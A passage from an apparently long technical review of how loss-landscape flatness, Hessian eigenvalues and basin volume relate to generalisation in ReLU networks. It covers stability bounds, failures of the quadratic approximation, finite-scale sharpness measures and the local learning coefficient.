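Rescaling the neuron changes the two terms on the left but not the right-hand side, which depends on the weights only through their product w₁w₂. That product is the slope change at the knot, up to sign, and the factor after it is one of the two expressions in the definition of g. The knot doesn't determine on which side the neuron is active, so the theorem uses the smaller expression. Summing over the neurons gives the bound. If several neurons share a knot, their slope changes can partly cancel, but this makes the integral smaller, so the bound still holds.

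The proof requires the loss to be twice differentiable, but it isn't when a knot falls exactly on a training input, which tends to happen with very large learning rates. A second theorem in the paper covers such cases by adding an error term, which is small if the network has few neurons beyond those needed to represent the function, compared with the number of examples.

Mulayoff and colleagues also tested how close the floor is to the true minimum sharpness. They trained networks with 80 hidden neurons on ten random points, using learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5. Higher rates produced smoother functions, with most of the smoothing near the middle of the data. The floor stayed fairly close to the sharpness of the flattest weights they could find for each function. One network trained with a high learning rate learned a function that was flat in the middle but bent strongly outside the data,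 where g is zero.

### From less bending to better generalisation

An exact fit is a poor aim when the labels are noisy. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed this assumption. If the inputs lie between −M and M, with M at least 1, and the training loss is L, their bound is

∫|f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ (λ − 1)/2 + M√(2L).

The new term limits how far the residual part of the Hessian can offset the other part.

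The bound implies that a network can't fit noise at a flat minimum. Suppose the true function is zero, the n inputs are evenly spaced, and the labels are noise with standard deviation σ. Neighbouring labels typically differ by about σ and the inputs are about 1/n apart, so a function through all the points needs slopes of about σn. The slope has to change by a similar amount at most of the n points, so the total bending is about σn². The largest eigenvalue must therefore grow at least in proportion to n², however many neurons the network has. Gradient descent can't settle at such a minimum unless its learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

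Two results on generalisation follow, both for an interval inside the range of the data where g stays above a fixed positive value. For evenly distributed inputs, this interval can be the middle two-thirds of the range.

- The generalisation gap of every sufficiently flat network with bounded outputs shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors.
- Suppose also that the true function has limited bending, the weights are bounded, and the network fits the training labels at least as well as the true function does. Then its mean squared error against the true function shrinks at least as fast as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors. No method can achieve a better rate for this class of functions.

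With 32 times as many examples, the first bound falls to a quarter of its value and the second to a sixteenth. The results don't prove that gradient descent will reach a network that meets the conditions, but Qiao and colleagues found in experiments that it did so at a wide range of learning rates.

Here flatness does affect generalisation by making the function simpler. Low curvature limits how much the function can bend, so it can't follow the noise closely. But if the true function bends a lot, a network that is too flat can't fit it. In the experiments, the error first fell and then rose as the learning rate increased.

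### Several inputs

With several inputs, each neuron's knot becomes a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional *hyperplane* where the slope changes. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to this case, again for an exact fit. The slope change is now the neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. The bound weights this change by g, which depends on the training inputs on either side of the hyperplane.

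The floor on sharpness depends strongly on the architecture. For example, the graph of relu(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) is a small pyramid on a flat plane. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron folds the graph along an entire line, but the pyramid's edges stop at its base. To approximate the pyramid more closely, the network needs more and more neurons whose folds cancel outside it. Nacson and colleagues prove that the weighted bending grows without limit as the approximation improves, and so does the sharpness. A network with two hidden layers can compute the pyramid exactly with five ReLUs, and gradient descent with a fixed learning rate was able to converge to weights that do this.

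A high floor on sharpness means that a function is hard to build from the parts a particular architecture provides. It doesn't mean that the function needs a long description, since the pyramid has a very short formula. Nacson and colleagues also prove a partial converse. When the number of inputs is odd, a network with one hidden layer can approximate, as closely as desired, any sufficiently smooth function that fits the data, while its sharpness stays below a fixed limit.

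Networks with 200 hidden neurons were trained on 512 real images to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Larger learning rates gave flatter minima, less weighted bending and better accuracy on new images. These results agree with the theory, though the task was easy and the networks were small.

### Why many inputs weaken the limit

The bound only weakly limits the function near the edge of the data, and in high dimensions most of the data lies near the edge. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, without assuming that the network fits the data exactly. If a neuron's hyperplane lies at distance t from the centre, its weight g is roughly (1 − t)^(d+2). Halfway to the edge, g is about 1/8 of its value at the centre when d = 1, and about 1/4,096 when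 d = 10.

A neuron near the edge is active on only a few examples, so it can have large weights with little effect on the curvature. There are only two edges in one dimension, but the number of separate directions in which a neuron can cut off its own small cap of the ball grows exponentially with the dimension. A flat network in high dimensions can therefore use many such neurons, each fitting the noise in a few examples. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*.

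They prove that the generalisation gap of flat networks shrinks to zero at a rate of at least n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, but in the worst case it can't shrink faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that worst-case limit, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data when d = 10 and more than 10¹⁵ times as much when d = 100. For networks that minimise the training loss plus a weight-decay penalty, the known bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

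Liang and colleagues observed the same mechanism when they trained a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue stayed around 2.2, and each neuron was active on at most about 10% of the examples. The mean squared error against the true function was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01, all the neurons stayed active and the error was 0.055.

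These networks had learned a rough function although the true one was a plane, so low curvature limited neither complexity nor the generalisation gap. The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer and data spread evenly through a ball. Real images and text are not distributed like this, and the paper leaves other distributions and deeper networks to future work.

### Deeper networks

For deeper networks there is a weaker result that uses the first layer. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, point out that the first layer multiplies its weights by the inputs, so sensitivity to one is related to sensitivity to the other. Let W be the first layer's weight matrix, x the input, and δ the gradient of the output with respect to the product Wx. The derivatives of the output with respect to W are the entries of δxᵀ, and its gradient with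 respect to x is Wᵀδ. At an exact fit under squared error, it follows that

the average of ‖x‖² · ‖∇ₓf(x)‖² ≤ ‖W‖² × the trace of the Hessian,

where ‖W‖ is the most by which W can stretch a vector. This holds for any number of layers. If the trace and the first layer are both small, the function can't be steep at the training inputs (unless an input is close to zero).

But the bound depends on the product of the two. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) give an upper limit of 1.4 on the slope, while (100, 0.01) give 10,000, although the slope is 1 in both cases. Nacson and colleagues make the same criticism, since the norm of the first layer can be large. The bound also does not limit how the function behaves between the training inputs.

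In some architectures, the lowest sharpness a function can have doesn't depend on the function. In deep linear networks, according to Mulayoff and colleagues, minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp, so a preference for flat minima affects only how the network implements its function.

### Logistic loss allows flat minima that fit noise

Confident predictions lower the curvature of cross-entropy loss, which is also called logistic loss when there are two classes. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, show that this effect can entirely remove the limit that low curvature places on how much the learned function bends.

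They place n evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1 and give them any labels at all, including random ones. Then they construct a network with one hidden layer whose logit is γ at every example of one class and −γ at every example of the other, with nearly straight lines in between. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 100, this expression is 4.5 at γ = 10, 0.0004 at γ = 20 and 0.00000003 at γ = 30. If the labels alternate, the function crosses zero 99 times, and its slopes become steeper as γ grows. The minimum can therefore be as flat as we like while the function becomes rougher. With squared error, the sharpness of the same kind of zigzag grows with n².

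Rescaling only makes simple functions look sharp. Qiao and Wang's example shows that a flat minimum can compute a complicated function that fits noise, and that the sharpness of such functions has no positive lower bound.

Qiao and Wang also prove that flatness still restricts bending where the predictions are uncertain, though the restriction weakens as the predictions become more confident. If the network's expected loss on fresh labels approaches the best possible value as the data grows, flatness gives a nearly optimal rate of improvement between the leftmost and rightmost regions of uncertainty. They also bound the generalisation gap of networks with small weights, which can't have such extreme logits. In their simulations, larger learning rates still led to simpler and smoother functions, so gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the bad solutions.

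### The flattest networks do not always generalise

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined whether the flattest two-layer ReLU networks that fit the data all generalise, as they should if flatness were enough for generalisation. They found three possible outcomes, depending on the architecture and the data distribution.

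1. Flatness provably implies generalisation.
2. Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to generalise too.
3. Some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but the algorithms still find networks that generalise well.

In the third case, low sharpness can't fully explain why the algorithms succeed, because networks that generalise badly can also have low sharpness. Something else about the training must favour the networks that generalise well. These results concern generalisation, and a flat network that generalises badly may still compute a simple but wrong function.

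### Which part of a classifier the Hessian describes

The eigenvectors of the Hessian can contain information about the function that the eigenvalues don't. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that the number of large eigenvalues rose with the complexity of the boundary between classes, and they also examined the corresponding eigenvectors.

For any input, they took the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the network's own predicted class as the label. They measured the cosine of the angle between this gradient and each of the top Hessian eigenvectors. For inputs near the decision boundary, the cosine was usually close to 1 or −1 for one of the eigenvectors, and it changed sign where the input crossed the boundary. In their simplest example, a network separated five points on a line into two classes, with a boundary at two places. The Hessian had two large eigenvalues, and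 each one's eigenvector matched one of those places.

Moving the weights along a top eigenvector therefore shifts one section of the boundary. This makes sense for a well-trained classifier, because a small change in the weights mainly affects examples close to changing class. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue corresponded to the section closest to the training data.

Sabanayagam and colleagues used this to define a new measure, the share of eigenvectors whose average alignment with the training examples' gradients is clearly above zero. They compared it with the usual measures on a two-dimensional dataset with three classes and on images of the digits 0, 1 and 7, averaging the values over five runs.

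| Data and starting weights | Share of aligned eigenvectors | Hessian trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, ordinary | 0.055 | 0.176 | 0.114 |
| Three classes, unusually large | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Three classes, fitted to random labels | 0.156 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Digits, ordinary | 0.037 | 6.288 | 3.758 |
| Digits, fitted to random labels | 0.109 | 0.945 | 0.479 |

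On the three-class data, where the boundary is visible, the network with the most complicated boundary had the smallest Hessian trace and top eigenvalue. Ranking the three networks from flattest to sharpest would order them from most to least complicated. Confidence may explain this, since the networks with complicated boundaries had weight norms about five times as large as the ordinary network's, and larger weights tend to produce larger logits. The share of aligned eigenvectors ranked all three networks correctly by complexity.

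The new measure uses only the training examples, so it can miss complicated parts of the boundary that lie far from all of them. It also doesn't account for how close the boundary runs to the data. On a checkerboard-like dataset, Sabanayagam and colleagues compared a nearly straight boundary that passed close to some examples with a more winding one that stayed farther away. The winding boundary generalised better, but the two networks had almost the same score.

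## Where the quadratic approximation of the loss breaks down

The Hessian describes the curvature of the loss only at the point where we compute it. Basin volume depends on the loss some distance away, which the quadratic approximation estimates by assuming that the curvature stays the same. The estimate is inaccurate when some curvatures are zero, when higher-order terms dominate close to the minimum, or when a ReLU switches on or off nearby.

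### Zero eigenvalues and the constant that hides them

Under the quadratic approximation, a basin's volume is proportional to 1/√det(H), where H is the Hessian of the loss. A deep network's Hessian has zero eigenvalues, so this volume is infinite. The usual fix is to add a small constant c to every eigenvalue.

Hebbar's blog post *Hessian and Basin volume* gives two reasons for such a constant. First, weight decay adds real curvature in every direction, and c should include it. Second, volume very far from the starting weights hardly matters, because training never gets there. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ, adding k/σ² to c accounts for this, where k is roughly 1. Hebbar calls this only somewhat principled, since σ could equally well describe the size of the weights at the end of training.

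A reader of the post suggested dropping the zero eigenvalues and multiplying the others. This replaces the infinite width of each completely flat direction with a width of 1, whatever the units. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies the estimated volume by 100, while a dropped zero leaves it unchanged, so making that direction completely flat would shrink the estimate a hundredfold.

Adding c avoids this jump, but the result then depends on c. Each zero eigenvalue contributes −½ ln c to the logarithm of the volume. With 1,000 zero eigenvalues, lowering c from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ adds ½ × 1,000 × ln 1,000, or about 3,454 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The estimated volume grows by a factor of 10^1,500. When two minima have different numbers of zero or very small eigenvalues, c can decide which of them counts as flatter:

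| Eigenvalues | Relative volume, c = 10⁻³ | Relative volume, c = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 31.6 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 90.9 | 100 |

The constant c is a loss tolerance ε divided by σ², where σ is the standard deviation of Gaussian weights centred on the minimum. Averaging e^(−L/ε) over these weights measures the share of them whose loss is within roughly ε of the minimum. Under the quadratic approximation, each eigenvalue λ contributes a factor of √[c/(λ + c)] to this average. In the Bayesian calculation, ε is 1/n, where n is the number of examples. With σ = 0.1, a c of 10⁻³ therefore corresponds to 100,000 examples and a c of 10⁻⁶ to 100 million. No single value of c is correct, because which basin is larger can depend on the tolerance.

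One can also estimate the volume without the Hessian, by measuring how far the weights can move in random directions before the loss exceeds the tolerance. Hebbar points out that this method has the same problem. The true volume is usually infinite, so the median estimate keeps growing with more samples.

### Effective dimension

Instead of the volume, we can estimate how many directions the data constrain. The *effective dimension* is

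Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c).

David MacKay used this sum in his 1992 Bayesian work, and Maddox and colleagues applied it to modern deep networks in 2020. An eigenvalue much larger than c adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. Exact zeros add nothing for any c, so they are no longer a problem. If the tolerance c falls by 1%, the averaged volume above falls by a percentage equal to about half this sum, the effective dimension.

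Small eigenvalues still make the effective dimension depend on the choice of c. Suppose a Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 eigenvalues of 10⁻⁴. Its effective dimension is about 20 for c = 10⁻² and about 1,000 for c = 10⁻⁶. If a wide gap separated large and small eigenvalues, any c inside it would give about the same count. But *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimated the spectrum of a language model with 150 million parameters over six orders of magnitude, and found that the smaller eigenvalues it could resolve follow a power law, which has no such gap. For example, if the i-th largest of a million eigenvalues is 1/i, the effective dimension is about 6,900 for c = 10⁻³ and 46,000 for c = 10⁻⁴.

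Rescaling also changes the effective dimension. In the network w₂·relu(w₁x), the effective dimension equals the damped trace from earlier, which differs between the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) even though both compute the same function.

### Curvature at the bottom and width higher up

Even where every eigenvalue is positive, the curvature may say little about the width of the basin. Take two losses with a single weight, both with their minimum at w = 0:

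- 0.001w² + w⁴ has a curvature of 0.002.
- √(w² + 0.0001) − 0.01 has a curvature of 100.

The second minimum is 50,000 times as sharp as the first. The table gives each basin's half-width under the quadratic approximation and its true half-width.

| Loss tolerance | First loss: predicted, true | Second loss: predicted, true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.032, 0.025 | 0.00014, 0.00014 |
| 0.01 | 3.16, 0.32 | 0.014, 0.017 |
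| 1 | 31.6, 1.00 | 0.14, 1.01 |

At a tolerance of 1, the two basins are equally wide. In the first loss, the w⁴ term overtakes the quadratic term at w = 0.03, so the basin is much narrower than the quadratic approximation predicts. The second loss curves sharply at its minimum but soon becomes almost linear, so at w = 1 its quadratic approximation predicts a loss of 50, while the true loss is 0.99.

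Choosing a small enough tolerance makes the quadratic approximation accurate for both. That isn't possible when the curvature at the minimum is exactly zero. A comment under the post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives the example L = w^(2k). The second derivative at zero is 0 for k = 2, 3 and 4 alike, but at a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ the half-widths are 0.01, 0.046 and 0.1. (The learning coefficient, which the next section introduces, does tell them apart.)

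Cross-entropy causes a similar problem because its curvature vanishes as the predictions become certain. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports that Jules and colleagues found the quadratic approximation fundamentally inadequate near such solutions. For example, if a weight change lowers the logit in a two-class problem from 10 to 0, the second-order Taylor expansion predicts a loss of 0.0028. The true loss is 0.69, about 250 times as much.

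### How the loss grows around trained networks

Real networks seem to resemble the second example more than the first. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR images with full-batch gradient descent until the loss had almost stopped falling. They then plotted the loss along the gradient direction at a point on the training path. In all three networks, the loss grew more slowly than a quadratic function on both sides of its lowest point, which they call *subquadratic growth*. The Taylor expansion still holds, but only in a very small region.

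Over a longer stretch of the same line, a VGG network's loss had a small, sharp well inside a large, flat one. The loss along a random direction looked similar. The Hessian at the bottom describes only the inner well, so a network could count as sharp even though the larger well is flat. But these plots show only single lines through a space with millions of dimensions, and they don't measure volume.

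Subquadratic growth also affects where in the well training ends up. Suppose we run gradient descent on the second example with a learning rate η of 0.1. The curvature at the minimum is 100, which is above the stability limit 2/η = 20, so the weight can't settle there. Ma and colleagues prove that for losses of this shape, the weight ends up jumping back and forth between two points from almost any start. Here the points are w = 0.049 and w = −0.049. The curvature at both is only 0.8, but its average between the minimum and either point is exactly 20. A Hessian computed at the last training step could therefore miss most of the curvature nearby.

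Deep networks behave less simply than this, because the jumps also push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the measured sharpness near 2/η.

### When a ReLU switches nearby

A ReLU's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and the Hessian on one side of the kink contains no information about the other side. Suppose the next layer multiplies a unit's output relu(w) by 100, and the target is 0. At w = −0.001 the unit is off, so the loss, its slope and its curvature are all zero. Raising w by 0.011 turns the unit on, which raises the network's output to 1 and the squared-error loss to ½.

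Kinks can also make a basin look much narrower than it is. Ma and colleagues combine three ReLUs that share one weight w, so that an example with input x and target 0 has a loss of w²x² as long as |wx| is below 1, and a loss of 1 beyond that. With the three inputs 1, 10 and 100, the average loss has these curvatures:

| Distance of w from 0 | Curvature |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 6,734 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 67 |
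| 0.1 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Above 1 | 0 |

At w = 0.1 the quadratic approximation predicts a loss of 33.7, but the true loss is 0.67. The largest input accounts for 99% of the curvature at the minimum but stops mattering once w is 0.01 from the minimum. If the inputs are spread evenly over a range, the separate steps merge into a single curve that flattens away from the minimum. Ma and colleagues suggest that training data with very different magnitudes is one cause of the subquadratic growth they measured.

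The quadratic approximation can fail in a similar way for smooth networks. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* mentions that the softmax in an attention layer can saturate so completely that no gradient passes through it. Small changes to the weights that feed into it then don't affect the loss, although larger ones may.

### How far a quadratic model predicts training

Two 2026 studies of language models seem to disagree about how serious these failures are. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang et al., 2026) compared real training with training on the second-order Taylor expansion of the loss around a checkpoint, for models with up to 787 million parameters. Training on this quadratic approximation diverged at every learning rate tested, while real training stayed stable.

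The cause was negative curvature. Along a direction with eigenvalue −1, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the distance from the stationary point by 1.01 at each step, so the distance grows about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps. A lower learning rate only delays this. Cai and colleagues found negative eigenvalues throughout pretraining, though the most negative one was smaller in absolute value than the largest positive one. These models are therefore not at a minimum of the loss, and the formula for basin volume doesn't apply to them. Adding a constant c to every eigenvalue would help only if c were larger than the absolute value of the most negative one, and c would then dominate all the smaller positive eigenvalues.

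Correcting for negative curvature revealed a second failure that, unlike the first, depends on the learning rate. In one run, the quadratic version was stable at the learning rate used in training but diverged when the rate was raised by 20%. At most checkpoints, the learning rate above which it diverged was close to the training rate. The two were not close when the batches were small or when the training rate was small enough, for example after decay.

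Meterez and colleagues got better results from a quadratic that keeps only the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues. They trained their 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training, and continued from each one with the quadratic in place of the real loss. They then measured how long the fall in loss stayed within 10% of the true fall. It stayed that close for at most 0.3% of training from the 10% checkpoint, 0 to 1.9% from the 50% checkpoint (depending on batch size), and 8.4 to 10% from the 90% checkpoint. The longest stretch they tested was 10% of training.

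They also tried an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights but keeps the exact cross-entropy loss. With one sequence per batch, starting at the 70% point, this approximation was accurate for 4.5% of training, compared with 1% for the quadratic. So in that case, much of the quadratic's error came from the shape of cross-entropy rather than the network.

The two studies are compatible because Meterez and colleagues left out the negative curvature that made the full quadratic diverge. Their results show that a quadratic can predict where training goes next, at least late in training. But basin volume depends on the loss in every direction, including the many that training never takes, and neither study tests whether a quadratic is accurate in all of them.

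### Measuring the rise in loss over a finite distance

If the Taylor expansion is the problem, we can change the weights by a substantial amount and measure the loss directly. Cheng and colleagues tested whether this makes sharpness a better predictor of the generalisation gap, which they define as test loss minus training loss. Their finite-scale version of the trace is average-case adaptive sharpness divided by σ², where σ is the size of the noise relative to each weight. Their finite-scale version of the largest eigenvalue is the maximum, over directions v of length 1, of

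[L(w + σ|w|v) + L(w − σ|w|v) − 2L(w)] / σ²,

where |w|v multiplies each entry of v by the size of the matching weight. For the main results σ is 0.5, so the noise is typically half as large as the weight itself.

They paired each of these two measures, and each of their counterparts from the scaled Hessian, with four measures of complexity, for sixteen pairs in total. Three of the complexity measures are computed from the weights: the weight norm, the path norm and the product of the layers' spectral norms. The fourth, the *function norm*, depends only on the function the network computes. It is the overall size of the logits on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each example's average logit.

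In each of twelve settings, they varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept the 24 to 58 networks with a training loss of at most 0.01. In some pairs of these networks, one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other. The *Pareto contradiction rate* is the share of those pairs in which that network has the larger gap. The table gives this rate for the Hessian trace and its finite-scale version.

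| Network and optimiser | Weight norm: Hessian, finite | Function norm: Hessian, finite |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.5%, 3.0% | 1.2%, 1.5% |
| VGG-13, SGD | 13.4%, 6.0% | 8.2%, 2.8% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, SGD | 49.5%, 3.4% | 4.1%, 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, SGD | 61.0%, 3.0% | 5.4%, 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9%, 10.1% | 44.1%, 3.6% |
| VGG-13, AdamW | 8.8%, 7.3% | 18.0%, 6.7% |
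| ResNet-18 without normalisation, AdamW | 42.5%, 10.5% | 32.5%, 6.0% |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, AdamW | 17.0%, 4.5% | 28.4%, 6.0% |
| Wide ResNet, SGD | 2.4%, 2.1% | 4.6%, 1.7% |
| Wide ResNet without normalisation, SGD | 51.0%, 40.0% | 27.7%, 31.3% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8%, 7.0% | 40.6%, 9.4% |
| Vision transformer without normalisation, AdamW | 24.5%, 39.5% | 16.7%, 12.8% |

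The first eight rows use CIFAR-10 and the last four use CIFAR-100. Finite perturbations lowered the share of wrongly ordered pairs in 11 of the 12 settings with the weight norm and in 10 with the function norm. The perturbation distance mattered much more than the choice between trace and largest eigenvalue. For VGG-13 trained with SGD and without normalisation, the two Hessian measures paired with the weight norm gave 61.0% and 59.0%, and their finite versions gave 3.0% and 5.6%. The path norm and the spectral product did worse overall. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD and without normalisation, the Hessian trace combined with the spectral product ordered 80.6% of pairs wrongly. Using the finite trace instead lowered this to 4.4%.

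Linear regression of the gap on sharpness and complexity gave similar results. For VGG-13 trained with SGD, the Hessian trace and the function norm together explained 31% of the variance in the gap. Replacing the Hessian trace with the finite trace raised this to 97%.

The clearest failure is the wide residual network without normalisation, where no pair had a contradiction rate below 27.7%. In the regression with finite sharpness and the function norm, sharpness also had a negative coefficient, so sharper networks had smaller gaps at a given function norm. In the vision transformer without normalisation, the finite trace did worse than the Hessian when paired with the weight norm. The weight norm also did badly when Cheng and colleagues pooled the four CIFAR-10 architectures trained with SGD. Its contradiction rate with the finite trace was 29.9%, compared with 2.1% for the function norm.

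Sharpness alone can predict the gap poorly even when the rates in the table are low, because those rates exclude every pair on which sharpness and complexity disagree. For example, two independent measures that each order 20% of pairs wrongly would agree on 68% of all pairs and be wrong on only 5.9% of those. Cheng and colleagues also report each measure's error rate over all pairs, and here too the finite trace was much better than the Hessian trace, but far from reliable. For ResNet-18 trained with SGD, the finite trace ordered 13.3% of pairs wrongly and the Hessian trace 55.4%, which is slightly worse than chance. For the vision transformer with normalisation, the figures were 26.6% and 84.8%.

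The function norm's success is also limited evidence about complexity, because the norm mainly measures prediction confidence. Greater confidence can widen the gap in loss without moving the boundary between the classes.

### What a finite step leaves unsolved

Measuring curvature with a finite step avoids the Taylor error because it uses the true loss. In the two one-weight examples, the finite-scale eigenvalues with a plain step of 1 are 2.00 and 1.98, which matches the minima's equal widths at a tolerance of 1. With a step of 0.001, they are 0.002 and 99.8, almost the same as the Hessian values. The step someone chooses can therefore change which minimum is measured as sharper.

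The step size can reverse the effect of confidence. Suppose a correctly classified example has a logit proportional to a single weight, and we change the weight up and down by a fraction σ of its size. For very small σ, the formula gives 0.42 at a logit of 2 and 0.0045 at a logit of 10, so the confident network looks flatter. For σ = 1.5, which is enough to turn the logit negative, it gives 0.47 and 2.2. The confident network is now sharper because its logit becomes more negative, which gives a larger loss. This could partly explain why large perturbations predict the gap in test loss better than the Hessian does. If so, they partly measure confidence, as the function norm does.

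The measure also still depends on which weights are used to represent the function. Scaling the noise to each weight protects the measure against rescaling, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that networks have other redundancies. In the small attention example from earlier, the trace of the scaled Hessian was 221 times as large at one setting of the weights as at an equivalent one. The finite-scale trace differs by the same factor for every σ. With σ = 0.5, it is 1.125 at one setting and 248.6 at the other.

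## Degenerate parameters and the learning coefficient

When some Hessian eigenvalues are zero, the quadratic approximation gives the basin an infinite volume. Within a bounded region the true volume is finite, and it shrinks as we tighten the loss tolerance. In *singular learning theory*, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000, an exponent called the *learning coefficient* describes how fast the volume shrinks. It depends on how many directions in weight space affect the loss near the minimum, and how strongly. Smooth changes of coordinates don't alter it, but two settings of the weights that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients.

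### Where degenerate directions come from

Rescaling gives every hidden ReLU unit one direction in which the weights can move without changing the function. Networks have several other kinds of degenerate direction.

- **Unused units.** If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights don't matter. With 100 incoming weights, that is 100 degenerate directions.
- **Duplicated units.** If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so we can raise one and lower the other.
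- **Low-rank layers.** Suppose a linear network has 20 inputs, 10 hidden units and 3 outputs. The output layer ignores at least 7 of the 10 independent patterns of hidden activity. The first layer can add any multiple of any input to those patterns without effect, which gives 7 × 20 = 140 degenerate directions.
- **Dependence in the data.** If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the training loss.

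*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) describes more general forms of the last two. If the activations in a layer are linearly dependent over the training data, we can shift weight from one to another without changing any output on that data. The same freedom arises when the gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent. A group of ReLUs that are active on exactly the same examples behaves like a linear layer on those examples, so we can mix the units as well as rescale them.

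Rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, but some directions are flat only because of the training data, and moving along them can change the function. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, changing its weight doesn't affect the training loss but alters the output on any new image where that pixel is bright.

### Why most of the eigenvalues are close to zero

In 2016, Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun computed the Hessian eigenvalues of small networks before and after training. Most eigenvalues formed a bulk around zero, with a few scattered far from it. The researchers took this bulk to indicate how many more weights the networks had than they needed.

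*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces the bulk of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues to the symmetries of linear networks. A linear network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs has 460 weights. Multiplying the first layer by any invertible 20 × 20 matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the function unchanged, which gives 400 degenerate directions. The other 60 directions correspond to the 60 entries of the 3 × 20 matrix that the network computes.

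They then gradually turned this network into a ReLU network by multiplying negative inputs to the hidden units by 1 − s. The network is linear at s = 0 and has ReLUs at s = 1. The 20 eigenvalues for rescaling stayed at zero throughout. The other 380 rose from zero, most of them in proportion to s². Three of these joined the 60 large eigenvalues, but even at s = 1 a gap separated the remaining 377 from the largest 63. The eigenvectors of those 377 also stayed almost entirely within the 400 directions that had been degenerate in the linear network. The ReLU breaks most of the symmetries only weakly, so these directions have only a small curvature.

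Kühn and Rosenow also tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLUs and 410,880 weights. They first rescaled the data so that 100 directions in input space had equal variance and the rest had much less. Adding the same constant to all ten outputs doesn't change the softmax, so a linear version of the network should have 100 × 9 = 900 directions of high curvature in weight space. Of the remaining 409,980 directions, 383,232 come from the architecture's symmetries and 26,748 from the inputs with little variance.

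The ReLU network's leading eigenvectors matched this count. Apart from nine outliers, the top 900 had almost no overlap with the 409,980 directions, whereas a random vector would have an overlap of 0.998. Kühn and Rosenow could compute only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered about 95% of the 900-dimensional space, so the remaining eigenvectors must lie almost entirely in the other directions. The transition was much less sharp when the data were not rescaled, because the inputs' unequal variances also spread out the eigenvalues.

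Very few of these directions are exactly flat on all inputs. Rescaling accounts for 256 of the exactly flat ones, one per hidden unit, and the softmax accounts for another 128. Whether the nearly flat directions should count as degenerate depends on the loss tolerance.

### How the volume depends on the tolerance

Degeneracy affects complexity by changing the number of bits needed to specify the weights. Along a curved direction, the distance the weights can move before the loss rises by ε is proportional to √ε, so halving the tolerance ε takes half a bit more. A direction in which the weights can move freely without changing the loss requires no bits at any tolerance. If the data constrain 1,000 directions out of a million, halving the tolerance takes 500 more bits, compared with 500,000 if the data constrain every direction.

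Statisticians call a model *regular* if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere, and *singular* otherwise. A network with hidden units is singular, if only because swapping two units leaves its predictions the same. Swapping doesn't create a degenerate direction, since the swapped weights are usually far from the original ones, but the network's other redundancies do.

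Watanabe found the general law for how volume shrinks in singular models. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC. From here on, λ no longer stands for an eigenvalue. The LLC is always rational. The multiplicity m is a positive integer, usually 1, in which case the logarithmic factor disappears. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2 and the constant c contains the determinant of the Hessian.

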